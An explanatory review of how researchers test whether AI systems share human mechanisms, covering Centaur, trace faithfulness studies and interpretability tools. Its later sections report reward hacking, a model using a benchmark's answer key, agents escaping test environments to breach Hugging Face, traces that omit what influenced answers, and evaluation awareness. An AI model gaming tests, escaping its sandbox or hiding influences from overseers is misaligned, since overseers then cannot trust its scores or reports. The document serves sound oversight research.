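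*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a broader objection. It calls Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior" without cognition, and argues that such a model could fit almost any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur on a study in which participants predicted other players' moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% about artificial ones, much as the participants had been. This shows that the trained model doesn't predict all behaviour equally well, but the same network might still have fit the artificial players if its training data had come from them.

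Results from tests of human limits are harder to dismiss. Centaur's training data include a task in which people try to remember lists of digits. People lose track when a list gets too long, so a model with a human-like memory should too. According to Science (2025), critics point out that Centaur can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. One of these critics is Jeffrey Bowers. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that, in his team's tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Lengthening the list is the most useful kind of controlled variation because it takes the task beyond the range where models with and without the human limit would give similar answers.

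Response times gave Centaur what looked like independent support. People generally take longer to choose when they are more uncertain, a regularity known as Hick's law. Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's uncertainty by entropy, which for two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of a choice between two options is 1 when they are equally likely and about 0.47 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropy accounted for 87% of the variation in human response times, compared with 77% for the psychologists' models. Nobody measured Centaur's own response times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out that entropy is calculated entirely from the choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices well will therefore tend to predict response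 times well too, so its success with response times adds little evidence about how it works.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit to human choices is not unusual. They gave five ordinary language models information about the rewards in the treasure task. The best had an average error of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the 0.61 of the psychologists' model. But when the researchers removed reward information for the current round, the errors of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, and guessing between two options gives 0.69. A participant would not normally know the current round's reward before choosing, so the close match is poor evidence that ordinary models can do what Centaur does.

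Binz and colleagues mainly recommend Centaur as a tool for developing theories, which doesn't require Centaur to share a mechanism with people. In one case study, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, readable strategy did not. They used these choices to improve the strategy until it fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. The improved strategy is a hypothesis about the steps people take, and psychologists can test it in new experiments.

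### Training a model to pass

Rmus and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Centaur, included it in the second part of their study. They chose three tasks that they could present as text: the gambling task, the tile task and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. A new classifier classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, but less than 8% of each of the three agents' runs. Training on human choices therefore made Centaur's behaviour more human-like in details as well as results, though Centaur's training data included the gambling task.

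The researchers then trained other open models in two ways. Some learned only to predict people's individual choices. Others also received a penalty when their process features differed from the human average:

penalty = Σ *w*ₖ ((*f*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ)²

For each feature *k*, *f*ₖ is the model's value, *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ are the human average and standard deviation, and *w*ₖ is a weight. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a weight of 1, a model that repeats 70% of the time receives a penalty of 9, and one that repeats 50% of the time receives a penalty of 1. Training reduces the penalty whether or not the model learns to repeat choices for the same reasons people do.

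To see how far the effect extended, the researchers also held some features back from training and tested models on tasks they had not trained on. These are the average shares of runs that the classifiers judged to be human, across five model sizes:

| Training | Features used in training | Other features of the same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Human choices and process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

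For comparison, the first column uses the same features for models trained only on choices, which were not trained to match those features. Training on the features gave a clear advantage on those features, a small one on other features of the same task, and almost none on a different task. The largest model did best, with the classifier judging 90.5% of its runs to be human.

Yet that model, the largest, was further from people than any of the smaller models with the same training. Rmus and colleagues also measured the average distance between each model's features and people's, which for the largest model was 0.40 standard deviations. A classifier learns only what separates people from the particular machines in its training data, so it can classify a model as human even if the model doesn't behave much like a person.

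A process measure can thus become a training target, just as an outcome can. Once developers train on it, passing is weaker evidence of which mechanism a system has. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that developers cannot train on them all in advance. The results for their smallest model show why this would help. Before training, the model was on average 0.86 standard deviations from people. Training on process features reduced the distance to 0.06 on those features, but the distance was still 0.73 on tasks the model had not trained on.

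## Written reasoning and internal activity as evidence of process

Choices, errors and response times give only indirect evidence of a mechanism. Researchers can also read a language model's reasoning trace and sometimes examine the activity inside its network. That activity is part of the computation that produces the answer, but it consists of long lists of numbers that researchers have to interpret.

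### Does the trace mention what changed the answer?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't compare the two directly, so many of them plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint. Suppose it chooses C.
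2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as B.
3. If it now chooses B, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A judge reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint:

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers with an acknowledgement) / (all influenced answers)

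The models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the runs with a written hint, producing 10,276 influenced answers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues, who designed the six kinds of hint, found lower faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. But Young worded the hints more explicitly, the hosted model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria, so the higher figure doesn't show that traces have become more faithful.

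Faithfulness scores can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in several ways. The more lenient method in this table searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent traces without a match to three AI judges. The stricter method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

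| Hint, in brief | Lenient method | Stricter method |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key, and it says B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours B, then works through some chemistry and arrives at B. A search for phrases counts this as acknowledging the hint. A stricter judge may not, because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason. For the professor hint, 883 of 2,034 traces passed the lenient method and failed the stricter one, and only two did the reverse. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the lenient method and seventh under the stricter one.

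If a hint changed the answer and the trace never mentions it, the trace leaves out a cause. Some answers may have changed for other reasons, since Young ran each question only once without a hint and small changes to a prompt can alter an answer. A high rate of mentioning hints is weaker evidence that a model's traces are faithful in general, because the written hints are explicit sentences or labels in the prompt, which a model can easily repeat. The test doesn't cover habits from training, such as favouring the longest option, which would be harder for a model to report.

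Acknowledgement also depends on the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of the rate for another.

Readers who see only the final answer miss most of the acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, they appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to explain their choice.

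### Traces the model needs

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) asks whether a trace is "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it to reach its answer, or a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached.

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 38 by writing 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 8 = 376, then adding them to get 1,786. A researcher changes 376 to 386 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 1,796, it was using the written number. If it still answers 1,786, it may have already had the answer or noticed the mistake. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models, cutting the written reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

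A trace is more useful to an overseer when the model can't do the task without writing out its steps. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that reading traces remains an effective way to monitor models on tasks that require multi-step reasoning. But whether a task requires written steps depends on the model. A newer model may be able to solve a problem internally that an older one could solve only in writing.

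Even a trace that the model needs to reach its answer can leave out something important. The multiplication trace contains every number the model needs, but it wouldn't show whether the model had picked 38 because a professor suggested it. Similarly, an agent might write out the steps of a plan because it needs them, without writing down why it chose that goal.

Richardson and colleagues make a related distinction between carrying out a process and displaying one. Their example is systems in which several copies of a model debate a question. Given the same amount of computation, these debates don't reliably beat sampling several answers from a single model and taking the most common one. When they don't, the exchange of arguments looks like deliberation but adds little to the result.

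### What reading traces has uncovered

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and the tests use three particular lists. Code that stores the three sorted lists will pass every test, but it can't sort a fourth. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers of the score didn't intend.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read the reasoning traces of another that was learning to write code. In some traces, the second model wrote outright that it planned to get the tests to pass without doing the task. These attempts would have counted as successes if they had been judged by the test results alone.

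A trace or transcript can also show that a model reached a correct answer by an unintended method. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out from the style of the questions that it was probably taking a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. Its correct answer was therefore no longer a measure of the web research that BrowseComp was built to test.

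In a more serious case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) says the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A count of solved tasks would not have shown this.

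OpenAI has a system that monitors traces, but it wasn't running on these agents. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's retrospective estimate that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research then relied heavily on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Henry found no mention of the model's internal activations in METR's 91-page report.

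Traces can therefore be useful for oversight even when they are not fully faithful. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs and its traces reveal the cheating in seven of them. A monitor that reads every trace correctly would catch those seven, while a score that counts cheating as success would catch none. The other three cheating runs are among the 993 whose traces show no cheating, so a trace that shows none lowers the probability of cheating from 1% to about 0.3% but does not rule it out.

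Training can make reasoning traces more informative. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a method that teaches models to disclose reward hacking in their reasoning, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. The training targeted only this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the models' reasoning also became more informative about other influences on their answers.

### Reading activity and changing it

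As a network processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often search these for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a bridge or an error in code. A probe reads a property from the activations, as in the study that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and see whether the output changes.

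A very small network can show why a probe can't establish that a network uses a feature. Let *x* be 1 if a text mentions a bridge and 0 if it doesn't. Two units, *a* and *b*, both copy *x*, but the output depends only on *a*:

*a* = *x*,  *b* = *x*,  output = 3*a* + 0*b*

A probe can read *x* perfectly from *b*. But when the text mentions a bridge, setting *b* to 0 leaves the output at 3, while setting *a* to 0 changes the output to 0. Both units contain the information, but the network uses only *a* to produce the output.

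Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a well-known intervention involving the Golden Gate Bridge to explain what researchers have to show before they can say that a feature of a language model represents something. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its activity peaked only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

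The evidence so far was only a correlation. The researchers then fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude kept turning conversations to the bridge. When someone asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This showed that the feature could affect what the model wrote.

Interventions have weaknesses too. A network never reaches ten times a feature's normal maximum by itself, so this experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it does in ordinary use. Switching a feature off during a normal task is closer to ordinary use, but a lack of effect can be misleading. If the output of the small network were three times the larger of *a* and *b*, setting either unit to 0 would change nothing, because the other would still produce the same output. A researcher who tested one unit at a time might conclude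 that the network used neither.

A correlation can be enough for monitoring. A fever is a useful sign of infection whether or not it causes the other symptoms. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports finding an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and has built probes to detect it in real time. The probes' success shows that a model's internal activity differs in a recognisable way when it reward hacks, which is a weaker claim than the one in the report's title, that models "know" when they are doing it. The difference is still valuable if it also appears on new tasks and with new kinds of cheating.

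### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers with the model's own explanation of how it does so. They built a substitute for the network's layers that is easier to interpret, and used it to trace which features affected which others on a particular prompt. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

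For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths working in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Some features responded to a number near 36 and others to a number near 60. Together they indicated a total somewhere near 92.
- **Last digit.** Other features responded to one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9. They indicated a total ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

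When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph showed no such procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately, by being trained to produce correct answers.

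A correct answer alone can't distinguish these methods, and even a wrong answer might not. Suppose the size path gives 88 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 is then 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which would fit the two-path method better because forgetting to carry can only make a total too low. A researcher would need many such errors to learn from behaviour what the graph showed for a single correct answer.

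The study doesn't show that written carrying is always a false account of how Claude adds. Claude's explanation didn't match the computation behind its answer, but Claude gave that explanation after answering. If it had written out the digits and the carried 1 first, it might have used them to compute the answer, as in the multiplication example.

Beckmann and Queloz see language models' use of several mechanisms side by side as one of the main ways the models differ from people. In their view, the more general mechanisms don't replace the simpler rules of thumb, and both can contribute to the same task.

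Attribution graphs are also far from a complete account of how models work. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the method worked on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts. Adding small numbers suits the method unusually well because researchers know exactly what information the answer requires, which they don't for a long coding task.

### Translating activity into text

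A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of, but newer tools are meant to describe whatever the activity contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, turns one of its activations into a short text. The third, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

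If **h** is the original activation, *V* the verbaliser and *R* the reconstructor, training tries to reduce the error

error = distance between **h** and *R*(*V*(**h**))

Suppose a model is writing a couplet and has already chosen "rabbit" as the final rhyme. The description "this is a poem" leaves out the rhyme, so the reconstructor will probably produce the wrong numbers. Adding "rabbit" to the description should allow a better reconstruction. Anthropic found descriptions that included the rhyme while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, before it had written the rhyme.

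A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together. A phrase could help them rebuild an activation without meaning what a reader would take it to mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful explanations, so they checked the descriptions in other ways.

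Researchers checked whether the descriptions helped predict facts that the text implied, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. Researchers also changed the model's situation to see whether the descriptions changed as expected. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that signs of a model recognizing an evaluation shifted as predicted when researchers altered the relevant internal activity or made the test scenarios more realistic.

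The same issue reports that the method found signs of recognition in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a false-alarm rate of 4% in material from ordinary use. A result just over 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but the much higher rate on SWE-bench Verified is not. Anthropic's summary gives a rate below 1% for real conversations, so the false-alarm rate seems to depend on which conversations researchers use or how they count.

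Researchers could check some findings against evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal activity helped researchers trace the problem to faulty training data, which they could then inspect directly.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors had to find the motivation behind these habits without access to the training data that had produced it. They succeeded in only 12 to 15% of attempts with the translated activity, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

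The descriptions can also be wrong. According to one of the verbaliser's descriptions, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

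Readers can also easily mistake the wording of the descriptions, which comes from the verbaliser, for the model's private thoughts. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the verbaliser's first training examples came from Claude Opus 4.5, which researchers had asked to imagine what a model's thoughts might sound like. Later training kept the verbaliser close to that style. During a staged blackmail test, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The model's activity may well have carried information about the test being artificial, but the verbaliser produced the first-person sentence.

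The verbaliser's use is also limited by the computation it needs, since it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Interpretability at the end of 2026

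Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, has adopted more practical aims. Anthropic's team long hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

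One reason for Anthropic's change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the broader term *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

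Lindsey says that translating activity into text is proving more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment seems fair, given the invented details and the low success rate in the auditing test. A monitor can still be worth running alongside other safeguards if it sometimes catches what a trace leaves out.

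Some researchers remain hopeful about understanding networks in detail. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual neurons are active on few inputs, easy to describe briefly and predictable, although many researchers had considered them too tangled to study one by one. The work comes from Goodfire, and other groups have yet to show how far it helps with long, complicated tasks. Even with an accurate description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how neurons combine to produce a particular decision.

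The four methods need different kinds of access, and they fail in different ways:

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading traces | The full written reasoning | Plans and reasons that the model writes down | The trace leaves out a cause, or the model solves the problem without writing its steps |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | That the activity carries information about a property | The model doesn't use the information, or the probe stops working on new cases |
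| Interventions | The ability to change activations as the model runs | That a feature affects the output | An extreme change creates an unnatural state, or a second route hides the feature's role |
| Translation into text | Activations and two further trained copies of the model | Themes that nobody had thought to look for | The text contains invented details or claims about reasoning that nobody can easily check |
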